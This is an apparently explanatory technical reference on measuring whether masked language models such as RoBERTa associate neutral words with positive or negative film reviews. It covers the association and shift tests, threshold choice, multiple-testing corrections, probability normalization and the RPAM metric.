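Unlike Kurita and colleagues, Garg and colleagues do not divide a word's probabilities by its probability in a sentence without context. Their rule doesn't need this step, because dividing all of a word's probabilities by the same number scales the means and standard deviations equally and leaves every flag unchanged.

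Another option is to put the tested word in the prompt and measure the probabilities of pleasant and unpleasant words. *RPAM* (Hodel, West and Caliskan, 2026) does this for models that generate text from left to right. Its prompt is "These words are associated:" followed by the tested word and "and". This avoids some of the problems with the word list, because only the pleasant and unpleasant words have to fit the blank, and they are the same for every tested word. But the prompt doesn't include a review, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model treats the word in reviews.

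### The test step by step

1. Trim the review if necessary and add "It was [MASK]." to the end.
2. Run the model on the result. Convert the scores for the blank into probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and save the probability of each tested word.
3. Repeat this for all the reviews. Each word now has 2,000 probabilities from positive reviews and 2,000 from negative ones.
4. For each word, calculate the mean and standard deviation of both sets.
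5. Choose a threshold multiplier $m$ and apply the rule below.

Each run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so testing 400 words takes no more runs than testing one. Garg and colleagues' design needs 4,000 runs per model (this reference's own calculation). The individual probabilities are worth saving along with the averages, because you can use them to check which reviews caused a flag.

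The word is positive for the model if

$$\text{mean}_{\text{pos}} > \text{mean}_{\text{neg}} + m \cdot \text{sd}_{\text{neg}}$$

and negative if

$$\text{mean}_{\text{neg}} > \text{mean}_{\text{pos}} + m \cdot \text{sd}_{\text{pos}}$$

Otherwise it gets no flag. The rule uses the standard deviation of the group with the lower mean. For example, if a word is more probable after negative reviews, its negative mean has to exceed its positive mean by $m$ times the standard deviation of the positive group.

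### A worked example

Suppose that a word has the following results (the numbers are invented):

| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
| Standard deviation | 0.00002 | 0.00004 |

The negative mean is higher by 0.00002, which is exactly one standard deviation of the positive group. The test therefore flags the word as negative for any $m$ below 1. At $m = 1$ the two sides of the inequality are equal, so the test does not flag the word.

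The same gap would be only 0.5 standard deviations if measured with the negative group's standard deviation, and 0.63 if measured with a combined one (the square root of the average of the two squared standard deviations). Probabilities that are higher on average usually also vary more, so the group with the lower mean tends to have the smaller standard deviation. The rule therefore flags words more easily than it would with a combined standard deviation.

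Both standard deviations in the example are larger than the means. Because probabilities can't be negative, this is only possible if the word is very improbable after most reviews and much more probable after a few. The example fits a word with a probability of 0.00005 after 20% of the positive reviews, 0.000083 after 36% of the negative ones and practically zero after all the others. In a random pair of one positive and one negative review, the word is more probable after the negative one only 36% of the time. In about half of the pairs, its probability is practically zero after both (this reference's own calculations). So the rule can flag a word that does not "consistently" show the stronger association that Garg and colleagues have in mind.

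In an extreme case, one review is enough to get a word flagged. Suppose that "cheese" has a mean probability of 0.000001 in both groups, with a standard deviation of the same size. Then one of the 2,000 negative reviews ends with "And what was that smell?", and the probability of "cheese" in "It was [MASK]." jumps to 0.01 for that review. This raises the negative mean by 0.000005, or five standard deviations of the positive group, so the test flags "cheese" as negative at any $m$ below 5. The review also makes the negative group's standard deviation about 200 times larger, but the rule doesn't use that value. If it did, the gap would be 0.02 standard deviations (this reference's own calculations).

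WEAT's permutation test would catch this error. Shuffling the reviews' labels puts the odd review in the positive group half the time, and every shuffle gives a gap of about the same size in one direction or the other, so the real gap doesn't stand out from the shuffled ones. Researchers can run this test on every flagged word in a new study and repeat the calculation without the ten reviews that gave the word its highest probabilities. These checks matter most for words that reviewers seldom use, such as "conjecture" and "bacterial". The permutation test can't replace the threshold, because with thousands of reviews even trivial differences pass the test.

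If both groups have the same standard deviation, a gap of 0.5 on Garg and colleagues' scale equals a WEAT effect size of 0.49. Toney-Wails and Caliskan treat an association as strong from an effect size of 0.80, which would require a gap of about 0.87. Both conversions are this reference's own calculations.

### Does the probability follow sentiment?

The test only makes sense if the probabilities of words in the blank follow the sentiment of the review. Garg and colleagues checked this with 400 positive and 400 negative words. With RoBERTa-base, the difference between the two groups' mean probabilities had the correct sign for most reviews. But the average they printed for positive reviews, 0.0082, can't be right.

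The 400 positive words can't have a total probability above 1, so their mean is at most

$$\frac{1}{400} = 0.0025$$

Subtracting the mean of the negative words can only make the figure smaller. A difference of 0.0082 would require the positive words to have a total probability of at least 328% (this reference's own calculation).

The most likely explanation is a misprint for 0.00082, with an exponent of -3 in place of -4. This would fit the rest of the paper. Garg and colleagues write that extra training on sentiment examples improved the result, and they give 0.0011 as the new figure for positive reviews. That is an improvement on 0.00082 but would be an 87% drop from 0.0082. A programming error is also possible. If the program shortened several long words to the same first token, it would have counted that token's probability several times, and the limit of 0.0025 would no longer apply.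 But this wouldn't explain why Garg and colleagues describe a lower figure as an improvement.

The corrected figure makes the check look more convincing than it did in the previous section, because the gap after positive reviews is about 4 times the gap after negative reviews, not 43 times. Multiplying each gap by 400 gives the total difference in probability between the positive and negative words. After a positive review, the positive words together have 33 percentage points more probability than the negative words. After a negative review, the negative words have 8 points more (this reference's own calculations). RoBERTa-base therefore responds to sentiment in both directions, but much more clearly to praise.

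The check supports the association test only indirectly, because it still compares different words after the same review, while the test compares the same word after different reviews.

### Results for the two pretrained models

Garg and colleagues ran the test on the 400 neutral words with several thresholds. These are the results for $m = 0.5$, the lowest, for the two models as published, without extra training:

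| | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as positive | 0.75% (3 words) | 0.25% (1 word) |
| Positive words | "modular", "shone", "Tours" | "shone" |
| Flagged as negative | 17.0% (68 words) | 12.5% (50 words) |
| Examples of negative words | "obvious", "deadly", "vanilla", "cheese", "speculation", "sleepy", "economics" | "deadly", "screaming", "cheese", "speculation", "overtime", "overweight", "implicit" |

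The word counts are this reference's own calculations from the percentages. The paper prints ten of the negative words for each model, and six appear in both lists: "deadly", "cheese", "speculation", "systematic", "conjecture" and "vodka". Some overlap is expected because the two models were trained on the same text and tested with the same reviews. The paper calls the ten words the most biased, but they don't seem to be ranked by the size of the gap. "Carrots" is one of only three words that RoBERTa-base still treats as negative at the strictest threshold, yet it is missing from the model's ten words at 0.5.

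Chance can't explain this many flags. By this reference's own calculation, with 2,000 reviews in each group and equal standard deviations, random variation would typically change the gap by about 0.03 standard deviations, far less than the 0.5 needed for a flag. Apart from words that depend on a few odd reviews, the differences are real, but they aren't necessarily errors. "Obvious" and "sleepy" are ordinary complaints about a film, so a model that gives them a higher probability after a bad review has learned how reviewers write. "Economics" and "systematic" are harder to explain this way, so they are better candidates for a bias.

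Few of the flags are positive. In Garg and colleagues' table, the two models and their two further-trained versions have a total of 381 negative flags and 16 positive ones at $m = 0.5$, or about 24 negative flags for each positive one. Garg and colleagues write that the number of negative words is "96.0% higher" than the number of positive words, which would mean not quite twice as many, but 96.0% is the negative share of all the flags (this reference's own calculation).

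All words compete for the same total probability in the blank, which may explain the negative flags on many neutral words more simply than a real bias in RoBERTa would. If "great", "amazing" and other words of praise take up most of the probability after a good review, little is left for "economics". After a bad review, the probability may be spread more widely, leaving more for neutral words. For example, if words with a clear sentiment take 60% of the probability after good reviews and 40% after bad ones, the remaining words share 40% and 60%. The average neutral word is then 1.5 times as probable after a bad review, whatever it means. The polar-word check points in this direction, since the positive words have a large lead after good reviews and the negative words only a small one after bad reviews. Some of the 68 and 50 negative flags may therefore disappear once the probabilities are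 normalized.

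## Set the threshold and normalize the probabilities

The number of neutral words that the association test flags as biased depends heavily on the threshold multiplier $m$ and on the probabilities that go into the two means. Garg and colleagues tried three values of $m$ and used the model's raw probabilities. Using raw probabilities may also explain why nearly all the flags are negative.

### The threshold measures size, not certainty

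The multiplier $m$ is a cut-off for an effect size, which is the size of a difference, measured here in standard deviations. It isn't a significance test, whose result also depends on the number of reviews. For a word that is more probable after negative reviews, the rule compares $m$ with

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{mean}_{\text{neg}} - \text{mean}_{\text{pos}}}{\text{sd}_{\text{pos}}}$$

Statisticians call this Glass's delta, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of one group. To relate it to significance, one needs the standard error, which is the typical chance variation in the gap from one sample of reviews to the next. If both groups have the same standard deviation, the standard error of the gap, measured in standard deviations, is

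$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2000} + \frac{1}{2000}} \approx 0.032$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of reviews. A gap of 0.5 is therefore about 16 standard errors, and two are enough for significance at the 5% level. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the same conversion for psychologists. The table shows how large a gap has to be to count as significant, for a single word and for a word in a list of 400 (this reference's own calculations).

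| Reviews per class | Standard error | Significant gap, one word | Significant gap, 400 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 2,000 | 0.032 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 20,000 | 0.010 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

With 50 reviews per class, a word could exceed $m = 0.5$ and still fail the stricter test. With 2,000 reviews per class, every flagged word passes the test easily, unless a few unusual reviews produced the gap.

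Small samples carry the opposite risk, that a large effect size can appear when there is no bias. In *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023) simulated the older WEAT with 16 words and no bias. One sample, which they picked because it was unusual, had an effect size of 1.27. They object that WEAT averages each word's similarities before testing, which hides how much the similarities vary. The association test avoids this problem because it keeps a separate probability for each review.

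### Testing 400 words at once

If the true gap were zero for all 400 neutral words, a test at the 5% level would still flag about 20 of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of words, so each word needs a p-value below 0.000125 to be flagged. This keeps the risk of even one false flag below 5%. The last column of the table uses this correction.

A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false flags among all flags. The usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, has three steps:

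1. Sort the words by p-value, from smallest to largest.
2. Find the last word, at rank $k$, whose p-value is at most $0.05 \times k/400$.
3. Flag that word and all the words before it.

If 100 words pass, for example, the largest of their p-values can be up to 0.0125, which is 100 times the Bonferroni limit. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in language models, uses this procedure for its word-level tests. The correction covers the words within each comparison but not the study's nine domains and several models together, so the study presents patterns across domains as descriptive. In a comparison of 400 words across four versions of RoBERTa, patterns across the versions would also be best treated as descriptive.

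Permutation tests can supply the p-values if there are enough words to shuffle. *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2021) measured the gender associations of occupations by comparing each one with eight male and eight female words. Shuffling those 16 words showed a significant bias for only two occupations, whereas a test using word counts showed a significant bias for most of them. Sixteen words can be split into two groups of eight in 12,870 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.00016. No word in a list of 400 could therefore pass the Bonferroni limit (this reference's own calculation).

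The association test can shuffle 4,000 reviews instead, which removes this restriction. But the number of shuffles still limits how small a p-value the test can show, and with 1,000 shuffles it can't show one below 0.001. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis, 2020) used 100,000 shuffles, which would be enough here.

The same shuffles can correct for testing all 400 words at once. Each shuffle gives a maximum gap, which is the largest gap among the 400 words in either direction. A word is significant if its real gap is larger than 95% of these maximum gaps. This method also accounts for the tendency of the probabilities of similar words, such as "speculation" and "conjecture", to rise and fall together. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) more simply pools all the words into a single test, which can show that a model has some bias but not which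 words it affects.

All these methods test whether a gap differs from zero. With 2,000 reviews per class, that is a low bar, and what matters more is whether the true gap exceeds $m$. Geneticists have the same problem when they compare thousands of genes between two groups. According to *edgeR v4*, a 2025 paper on software for such comparisons, applying an effect-size cut-off and a significance test one after the other can let in more false discoveries than intended. The remedy is to test against the cut-off itself. With the formula in *Topconfects*, another paper on gene data, the p-value for an observed gap $x$ with standard error $s$ is

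$$p = 1 - F\left(\frac{|x| - m}{s}\right) + 1 - F\left(\frac{|x| + m}{s}\right)$$

$F(z)$ is the probability that a t-distributed variable is below $z$. For 4,000 reviews, the t-distribution is almost the same as the normal distribution. At $m = 0.5$, a word tested alone needs an observed gap of about 0.55 to be flagged, and a word in a list of 400 needs about 0.62 with the Bonferroni correction. The 2022 rule flags a word with a true gap of exactly 0.5 in roughly half of all possible samples of reviews (this reference's own calculations).

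### How much the count depends on the threshold

The test flagged these shares of the 400 neutral words as negative. The word counts were calculated from the percentages for this reference.

| Model | $m = 0.5$ | $m = 1$ | $m = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 17.0% (68) | 3.75% (15) | 0.75% (3) |
| RoBERTa-large | 12.5% (50) | 2.0% (8) | 0.25% (1) |
| RoBERTa-base, further trained | 36.2% (145) | 24.0% (96) | 16.2% (65) |
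| RoBERTa-large, further trained | 29.5% (118) | 16.5% (66) | 9.0% (36) |

RoBERTa-base has either 68 words flagged as negative or only three, depending on the chosen threshold. At $m = 1.5$, no model has any words flagged as positive.

Comparisons between models also depend on $m$. Further training on sentiment examples multiplies the number of negative words for RoBERTa-base by 2 at $m = 0.5$, by 6 at $m = 1$ and by 22 at $m = 1.5$. Garg and colleagues report that it increased the number of biased words by 124.6% for RoBERTa-base and 268% for RoBERTa-large. The 268% figure is the average of a 136% rise in negative words, from 50 to 118, and a 400% rise in positive words, from one to five. Counted together, the flags rise by 141% (this reference's own calculations).

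The paper's headline result is that 39.25% of the neutral words show a bias, but the paper does not give the model, test or threshold behind this figure. No row in the results tables for either test matches it. The closest total in the association test is 38.0%, for the further-trained RoBERTa-base at $m = 0.5$.

The 39.25% figure may count every word that at least one of the four models flags, but at $m = 0.5$ this doesn't fit the paper's other numbers. The two further-trained models have 145 and 118 negative flags, and Garg and colleagues report that 52.7% of the negative words are common to at least two models. With that overlap, the models must have flagged at least 173 different words, but 39.25% is only 157 words (this reference's own calculation). It is therefore better to quote a specific result, such as 17.0% for RoBERTa-base at $m = 0.5$.

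### Choosing a threshold

There is no correct value of $m$. The lowest value in the 2022 experiments, 0.5, is also the conventional mark for a "medium" effect (0.2 is small and 0.8 is large). Lakens calls these marks arbitrary and recommends comparing an effect with similar effects and explaining its practical consequences.

For this test, a word's gap can be compared with the gaps of words whose sentiment is clear. A gap of 0.6 for "economics" is large if "awful" has a gap of 0.7, but small if "awful" has a gap of 3. A researcher can use half of the 800 positive and negative words from VADER to find the smallest $m$ at which, say, fewer than 5% of the positive words are flagged as negative, and then check the error rate on the other half. The 5% is also a choice, but it is easier for readers to understand than a number of standard deviations.

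Publishing every word's score with a confidence interval is more useful than publishing only flags. With a threshold of 0.5, flags separate a word that scores 0.49 from one that scores 0.51, but treat "cheese", which scores 1.5, the same as a word that barely reaches 0.5. Readers who have the scores can also apply their own threshold.

### Choosing the unit

Probability gaps need a common unit, because a gap of 0.00002 may be large for "conjecture" but trivial for "familiar". *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) similarly proves that WEAT's raw word scores are not comparable in magnitude, but its standardized effect sizes are.

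Glass's delta suits experiments with a control group, whose standard deviation provides a natural unit. The association test has no control group, and its unit depends on the direction of the gap. In the invented example from the previous section, this choice of unit made the gap 1 standard deviation instead of 0.63. If a word's gap changes sign when the prompt changes, its unit changes too, so the two scores are hard to compare.

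The advice on this choice is mixed. Lakens recommends Glass's delta when the groups' standard deviations differ substantially. But in the simulations of *The accuracy of effect-size estimates under normals and contaminated normals in meta-analysis*, it was the least accurate of three effect sizes under exactly that condition. For ranking words, a pooled unit is more practical, because it gives each word one score with a sign:

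$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{\text{pos}} - \text{mean}_{\text{neg}}}{\sqrt{(\text{sd}_{\text{pos}}^2 + \text{sd}_{\text{neg}}^2)/2}}$$

The pooled unit also reduces the influence of odd reviews. In the earlier example, where a single review ends with a remark about a smell, the gap for "cheese" drops from 5 standard deviations to 0.03 (this reference's own calculation).

### Skewed probabilities

Even with a pooled unit, a few reviews can dominate a mean of raw probabilities. Taking the logarithm of each probability before averaging reduces their influence, because it turns ratios into differences. In the "cheese" example, the odd review multiplies the probability by 10,000, which adds 9.2 to one of 2,000 values on the logarithmic scale. The gap between the means becomes less than 0.01 standard deviations (this reference's own calculation, assuming the other probabilities follow a log-normal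 distribution).

Logarithms also make the result easier to explain. Valentini and colleagues define bias as the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities. In their Wikipedia data, "nurse" has a bias of 1.32 towards women, and since $e^{1.32} \approx 3.7$, it is 3.7 times as likely to appear near female words as near male ones. Similarly, raising $e$ to the difference in mean log probability for "cheese" gives how many times as probable the word typically is after a bad review as after a good one.

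Logarithms give the same weight to a rise from one in a billion to one in a hundred million as to a rise from 0.1% to 1%, so the score for verbs that don't fit the blank, such as "attaches", may consist mostly of noise. Researchers should exclude such words beforehand.

The difference between the median log probabilities is also worth reporting, because a few odd reviews hardly affect it. So is the chance that the word is more probable after a randomly chosen negative review than after a randomly chosen positive one, counting ties as half. This chance is the same for raw and log probabilities. If the values are normally distributed with equal standard deviations, a gap of 0.5 standard deviations corresponds to a chance of 64%, not far above the 50% expected with no gap (this reference's own calculation).

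A bootstrap gives a confidence interval for any of these measures:

1. Draw 2,000 positive and 2,000 negative reviews at random from the originals. The same review may come up more than once.
2. Recalculate the word's score.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

If a flag depends on one review, 37% of the draws (this reference's own calculation) will leave that review out, and the gap will disappear in those draws. The interval will then be very wide and start near zero. When several reviews are about the same product, it is safer to draw whole products rather than single reviews.

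### Competition from "great"

Logarithms don't remove the competition described in the previous section, in which words of praise leave less probability for neutral words after good reviews. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar effect in multiple-choice questions. When asked what a man should use to submerge himself in water, a model may give "whirlpool bath" a low probability, even though it is the best option listed, because "bathtub", which isn't listed, takes up much of the probability.

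To correct this, they divide each answer's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt. On the film-review sentences of SST-2, this raised the accuracy of a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters from 53.7% to 72.3%. Like the similar division by Kurita and colleagues, though, it would leave the association test's flags unchanged. To change them, the correction would have to differ from review to review.

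The formula for the model's probabilities shows why. If $s_w(r)$ is the score of word $w$ in the blank after review $r$, and $Z(r)$ is the sum of the exponentials of all the scores in the vocabulary, then

$$\log p(w \mid r) = s_w(r) - \log Z(r)$$

Averaging over the positive reviews and subtracting the average over the negative ones gives the word's gap:

$$D_w = \left(\bar{s}_{w,\text{pos}} - \bar{s}_{w,\text{neg}}\right) - \left(\overline{\log Z}_{\text{pos}} - \overline{\log Z}_{\text{neg}}\right)$$

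The second bracket doesn't contain $w$, so it is the same for every word. If "great" has a very high score after good reviews, $Z$ is larger for those reviews, which shifts every word towards the negative side by the same amount.

Using the scores without $\log Z$ doesn't solve the problem, because adding the same number to all the scores after a review leaves the probabilities unchanged. A score is therefore only meaningful in comparison with other scores after the same review.

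Biologists have the same difficulty with any measurement that comes as shares of a total. *Compositional data analysis enables statistical rigor in comparative glycomics* (Bennett, Lundstrøm and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem for glycans, the sugar chains on proteins and fats. Adding a large amount of one glycan to a sample lowers the shares of all the others, although their quantities haven't changed. In simulations, standard tests that ignored this had false-positive rates above 30% at modest sample sizes, and the rates rose as the samples grew. Similarly, adding more reviews would only make the misleading gaps in the association test more statistically significant.

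### Does competition explain the negative surplus?

The 2022 results only partly support this explanation. The supporting evidence is that RoBERTa-base responds much more clearly to praise (a lead of 33 percentage points) than to complaint (8 points), by the corrected figures in the previous section. The shift test, in which the neutral words don't compete for the blank, has the opposite surplus, with 57% of the neutral words classed as positive for RoBERTa-base and 31% as negative after five repetitions.

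The further-trained RoBERTa-base is harder to explain this way. Its leads are closer together, at 44 points after good reviews and 32 after bad ones (this reference's own calculation). If competition were the only cause, the surplus of negative words should shrink, but the number of negative words rises from 68 to 145. Further training may have made the probabilities more uniform within each class, which would reduce the standard deviations and make the same gap larger after normalization. Garg and colleagues don't report the standard deviations, so this is a guess.

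The gaps of all 400 words, not just the flagged ones, would give a clearer answer. If competition is the main cause, nearly all the words should lean slightly negative. If RoBERTa has learned something about particular words, most gaps should be close to zero, and a few words, such as "cheese" and "speculation", should lean strongly negative.

### Normalizing within each review

To remove the effect of competition, one can compare each neutral word with the other neutral words after the same review. With $C$ as the set of candidate words, here the 400 neutral ones, the normalized probability is

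$$q(w \mid r) = \frac{p(w \mid r)}{\sum_{u \in C} p(u \mid r)}$$

$Z(r)$ cancels out, and the new probabilities add up to 1 over the candidate words. In the following invented example, the candidates together have 40% of the probability after good reviews and 60% after bad ones.

| | After good reviews | After bad reviews | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical neutral word, raw | 0.0010 | 0.0015 | 1.5 |
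| Typical neutral word, normalized | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 1 |
| Word with a negative bias, raw | 0.0010 | 0.0030 | 3 |
| Word with a negative bias, normalized | 0.0025 | 0.0050 | 2 |

The typical word's apparent bias disappears, and the other word's shrinks but remains. The candidate set needs to exclude "great", "terrible" and other words with a clear sentiment, or they will again compete for probability.

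A few common neutral words can cause the same trouble on a smaller scale. If "familiar" takes up a large part of the candidates' probability after good reviews, the other 399 words will look negative. Subtracting the mean log probability of all the candidates avoids this, because each word then has equal weight:

$$\ell(w \mid r) = \log p(w \mid r) - \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{u \in C} \log p(u \mid r)$$

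This is the centred log-ratio, one of the two transformations that Bennett and colleagues use. The test then measures the difference between the mean of $\ell$ after positive reviews and its mean after negative reviews, in pooled standard deviations.

Normalizing forces the average gap over the candidates to be zero. If RoBERTa treated most neutral words as negative, the test could no longer detect it, and the few words without a bias would look positive. *Impact of data compositionality on the detection of microbiota responses* (December 2025) reports the same problem with bacteria. In an experiment where bacteria only increased, using shares instead of absolute amounts multiplied the false positives by five or six. The centred log-ratio made the results worse overall in that experiment, although it generally reduced the false positives when increases and decreases were balanced.

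A separate set of control words is therefore a better reference than the tested words. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak recommend such controls for word-embedding tests. For the association test, the controls should fit "It was ...", have human ratings very close to neutral and have no special meaning in reviews. The sum in the formula then runs over the controls only. The result is still relative, but it can reveal a bias that affects most of the tested words, as long as the controls don't share it.

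### RPAM, a metric built on normalization

The strongest evidence that normalization can matter comes from the Relative Probability Association Metric (RPAM), which Hodel and colleagues introduced in July 2026. They put the tested word in a prompt such as "These words are associated: cheese and". For longer phrases, they put the tested text in a short sentence beginning "This is".

To measure valence, Hodel and colleagues take the 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words from WEAT. They apply the exponential formula to the scores of these 50 words only, so that the 50 probabilities add up to 1. They then compare the mean for the pleasant words with the mean for the unpleasant ones. If $P$ is the pleasant words' total share, the difference is

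$$\frac{P}{25} - \frac{1-P}{25} = \frac{2P - 1}{25}$$

So the score depends only on how the probability divides between the two lists (this reference's own derivation). It works like choosing between "great" and "terrible", but with 25 words on each side instead of one.

They tested the metric on GPT-2 and two versions of Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. One of the Mistral versions had extra training to follow instructions. In a first experiment, all three models reproduced the human pattern in all ten standard WEAT comparisons. This evidence is limited because people show an association in all ten, so the experiment can't show whether the metric would find associations where people have none.

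The second experiment compared the scores with human judgments. With the main prompt, the rank correlations between the scores and students' pleasantness ratings of 399 words were between 0.67 and 0.71. When RPAM classified SST-2 sentences as positive or negative, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that combines missed cases and false alarms, was between 0.71 and 0.73, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

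In the third experiment, Hodel and colleagues asked the instruction-following Mistral model to rate the same words from 1 to 5. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its RPAM scores and 0.89 with the human ratings. RPAM therefore predicts the model's ratings fairly well, but asking the model directly predicts human ratings better than RPAM does.

To test the effect of normalization, they repeated the valence measurement on GPT-2 with the raw probabilities. The table gives the Pearson correlation with the human ratings.

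| Prompt | Raw probabilities | Normalized |
|---|---|---|
| "These words are associated: ..." | -0.37 | 0.79 |
| "This is ..." | 0.02 | 0.85 |

Without normalization, the metric is useless or gives results in the wrong direction. This is probably because the raw difference equals the normalized one multiplied by the total probability of the 50 words. If that total is 100 times larger after one tested word than after another, it can easily affect the metric more than the words' valence does.

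The two normalized figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Hodel and colleagues refined the prompts on GPT-2 with the same kinds of human data they used for validation. The rank correlations for GPT-2 are also lower, at 0.67 and 0.72.

### What carries over to RoBERTa

Hodel and colleagues didn't test RoBERTa or BERT. The closest model they tested was T5-small, which reads text in both directions but also generates it. Its correlations with the human ratings were 0.69 and 0.60. The calculation works for any model that assigns probabilities to words, including a masked one.

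Normalization may not improve the association test as much as it improves RPAM. Unnormalized RPAM compares scores between different tested words, so the total probability of the 50 words can distort the whole ranking. The association test compares each word with itself after different reviews, so differences between words largely cancel out, and normalization only corrects differences between the two groups of reviews. Normalization also doesn't help every model. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) found in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that it can be ineffective or even harmful in multiple-choice tasks.

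We can use the idea with RoBERTa in two ways. One keeps the reviews and normalizes over control words after each review. The other copies RPAM by giving the model "These words are associated: cheese and [MASK]." and measuring the pleasant words' share of the probability in the blank. The second version also works for words that don't fit the blank in "It was [MASK]", but without a review in the input, it can't show whether RoBERTa links "cheese" to bad reviews in particular.

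## Run the shift test

The shift test adds the tested word to the review. If adding five copies of "plight" to the end of a favourable review changes the model's prediction from "great" to "terrible", the word has shifted the prediction in a negative direction. The tested word doesn't have to fit the blank in "It was [MASK]" or compete with "great" to fill it, but the model has to classify text that nobody would write.

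### The procedure

1. Classify the trimmed review with the usual prompt and label words, and save the label.
2. Put $K$ copies of the tested word between the review and the prompt. Garg and colleagues used 5, 10 and 15 copies.
3. Classify the new text in the same way and save the second label.
4. Repeat this for all the reviews. Count the changes in each direction, separately for positive and negative reviews.

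With five copies, a short review might become "The soup was lovely. plight plight plight plight plight It was [MASK]."

The test needs far more computation than the association test because every word changes the input. For 400 words and 4,000 reviews, each value of $K$ takes 1.6 million runs of the model, plus 4,000 for the unaltered reviews. Using a random tenth of the reviews would reduce the 1.6 million runs to 160,000 but leave fewer label changes to count.

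The position of the copies may matter. In the original review, "It" refers to the soup or the restaurant. After five copies of a noun such as "plight", "It" could refer to that noun instead, so "terrible" may describe the plight rather than the meal. The end of the text may also carry extra weight. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) found signs that BERT relies most on the last part of its input when it looks for statements about cause and effect. A researcher can check whether RoBERTa does the same with reviews by repeating the test with the copies at the beginning.

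### Accuracy before and after

Garg and colleagues summarize the label changes as two differences in accuracy. If $A$ is the model's accuracy on the unaltered reviews of one class and $A'$ its accuracy after adding the word, then

$$\text{Neg\_Diff} = A_{\text{neg}} - A'_{\text{neg}} \qquad \text{Pos\_Diff} = A_{\text{pos}} - A'_{\text{pos}}$$

Neg_Diff and Pos_Diff are positive when accuracy falls. A word that pushes the model towards "great" causes new errors on negative reviews, so Neg_Diff is positive. It also corrects some old errors on positive reviews, so Pos_Diff is usually negative. Neg_Diff minus Pos_Diff is therefore above zero for a word that leans positive and below zero for a word that leans negative.

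This looks like a measure of correctness, but with equal class sizes the true labels cancel out. Suppose that there are $n$ reviews in each class. Before adding the word, the model labels $P$ of the positive reviews and $N$ of the negative ones as positive. Afterwards, the numbers are $P'$ and $N'$. The accuracy on positive reviews is $P/n$, and the accuracy on negative reviews is $1 - N/n$, so

$$\text{Neg\_Diff} = \frac{N' - N}{n} \qquad \text{Pos\_Diff} = \frac{P - P'}{n}$$

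$$\text{Neg\_Diff} - \text{Pos\_Diff} = \frac{(P' + N') - (P + N)}{n}$$

The numerator is the increase in the number of reviews that the model classifies as positive, whatever their true label. It equals the number of reviews that change to positive minus the number that change to negative. Because there are $2n$ reviews, the result is twice the change in the share of reviews classified as positive (this reference's own derivation).

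A company could therefore run the test on its own customer comments without paying anyone to label them. It would still need some labelled reviews to check that the model classifies praise and complaints correctly. The mix of reviews also matters, because the net change towards positive can't exceed the number of reviews that the model classifies as negative at the start. If almost all the reviews are praise, a word can cause a much larger net change towards negative than towards positive.

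The identity fails when the classes differ in size. With 300 positive and 100 negative reviews, Garg and colleagues' formula gives a flip among the negative reviews three times the weight of a flip among the positive ones, while the change in the overall share weights all flips equally.

### An example with counts

Take 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, and a word that causes these changes (the numbers are invented):

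| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 90 | 80 |
| Label changes to negative | 9 | 4 |
| Label changes to positive | 1 | 2 |
| Correct after | 82 | 82 |

Pos_Diff is 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08, and Neg_Diff is 0.80 − 0.82 = −0.02. The difference, −0.10, indicates a negative lean.

Someone without the labels would see only that the model called 110 of the 200 reviews positive before and 100 afterwards. The share of positive reviews fell from 55% to 50%, a change of −0.05, and doubling this again gives −0.10. Counting flips gives the same answer, since 3 reviews changed to positive and 13 to negative, and the net change of −10 divided by the 100 reviews in one class is −0.10.

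The net figure hides how many labels changed. A word that turns ten positive reviews negative and ten negative reviews positive has a net effect of zero, even though it makes the classifier worse. For RoBERTa-large, Garg and colleagues found that 2.25% of the neutral words raised the accuracy on both classes or lowered it on both. They suggest that these words are truly neutral, but a word can lower both accuracies and still favour one label. If it turns 60 positive reviews negative and 10 negative reviews positive, it has a net effect of 50 flips towards negative. It is better to publish all four counts for each word.

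### Results for the pretrained models

With five copies, the two models without extra sentiment training gave these results for the 400 neutral words:

| | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 57% | 63.2% |
| Examples | "shone", "dominant", "clout", "intrigue", "globalization", "Beans" | "renewable", "exercised", "sovereignty", "intrigue", "comedy", "Destiny" |
| Negative | 31% | 23.17% |
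| Examples | "deadly", "judgement", "screaming", "appeal", "obligation", "obligations" | "deadly", "judgement", "appeal", "skeletal", "December", "convict" |

The examples come from the ten strongest words in each direction. "Deadly", "judgement" and "appeal" are among the ten most negative for both models, and "exercised" and "intrigue" are among the ten most positive for both. "Obligation" and "obligations" appear together in one list, which is a good sign because a test that produced mostly noise would seldom rank two forms of a word so closely.

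Several of the negative words are legal terms. RoBERTa may have learned "judgement", "appeal" and "convict" largely from news about trials, whereas film reviewers usually use "appeal" to mean a strength. If so, the negative bias the test shows could cause errors in reviews. "December" and "Beans" are harder to explain.

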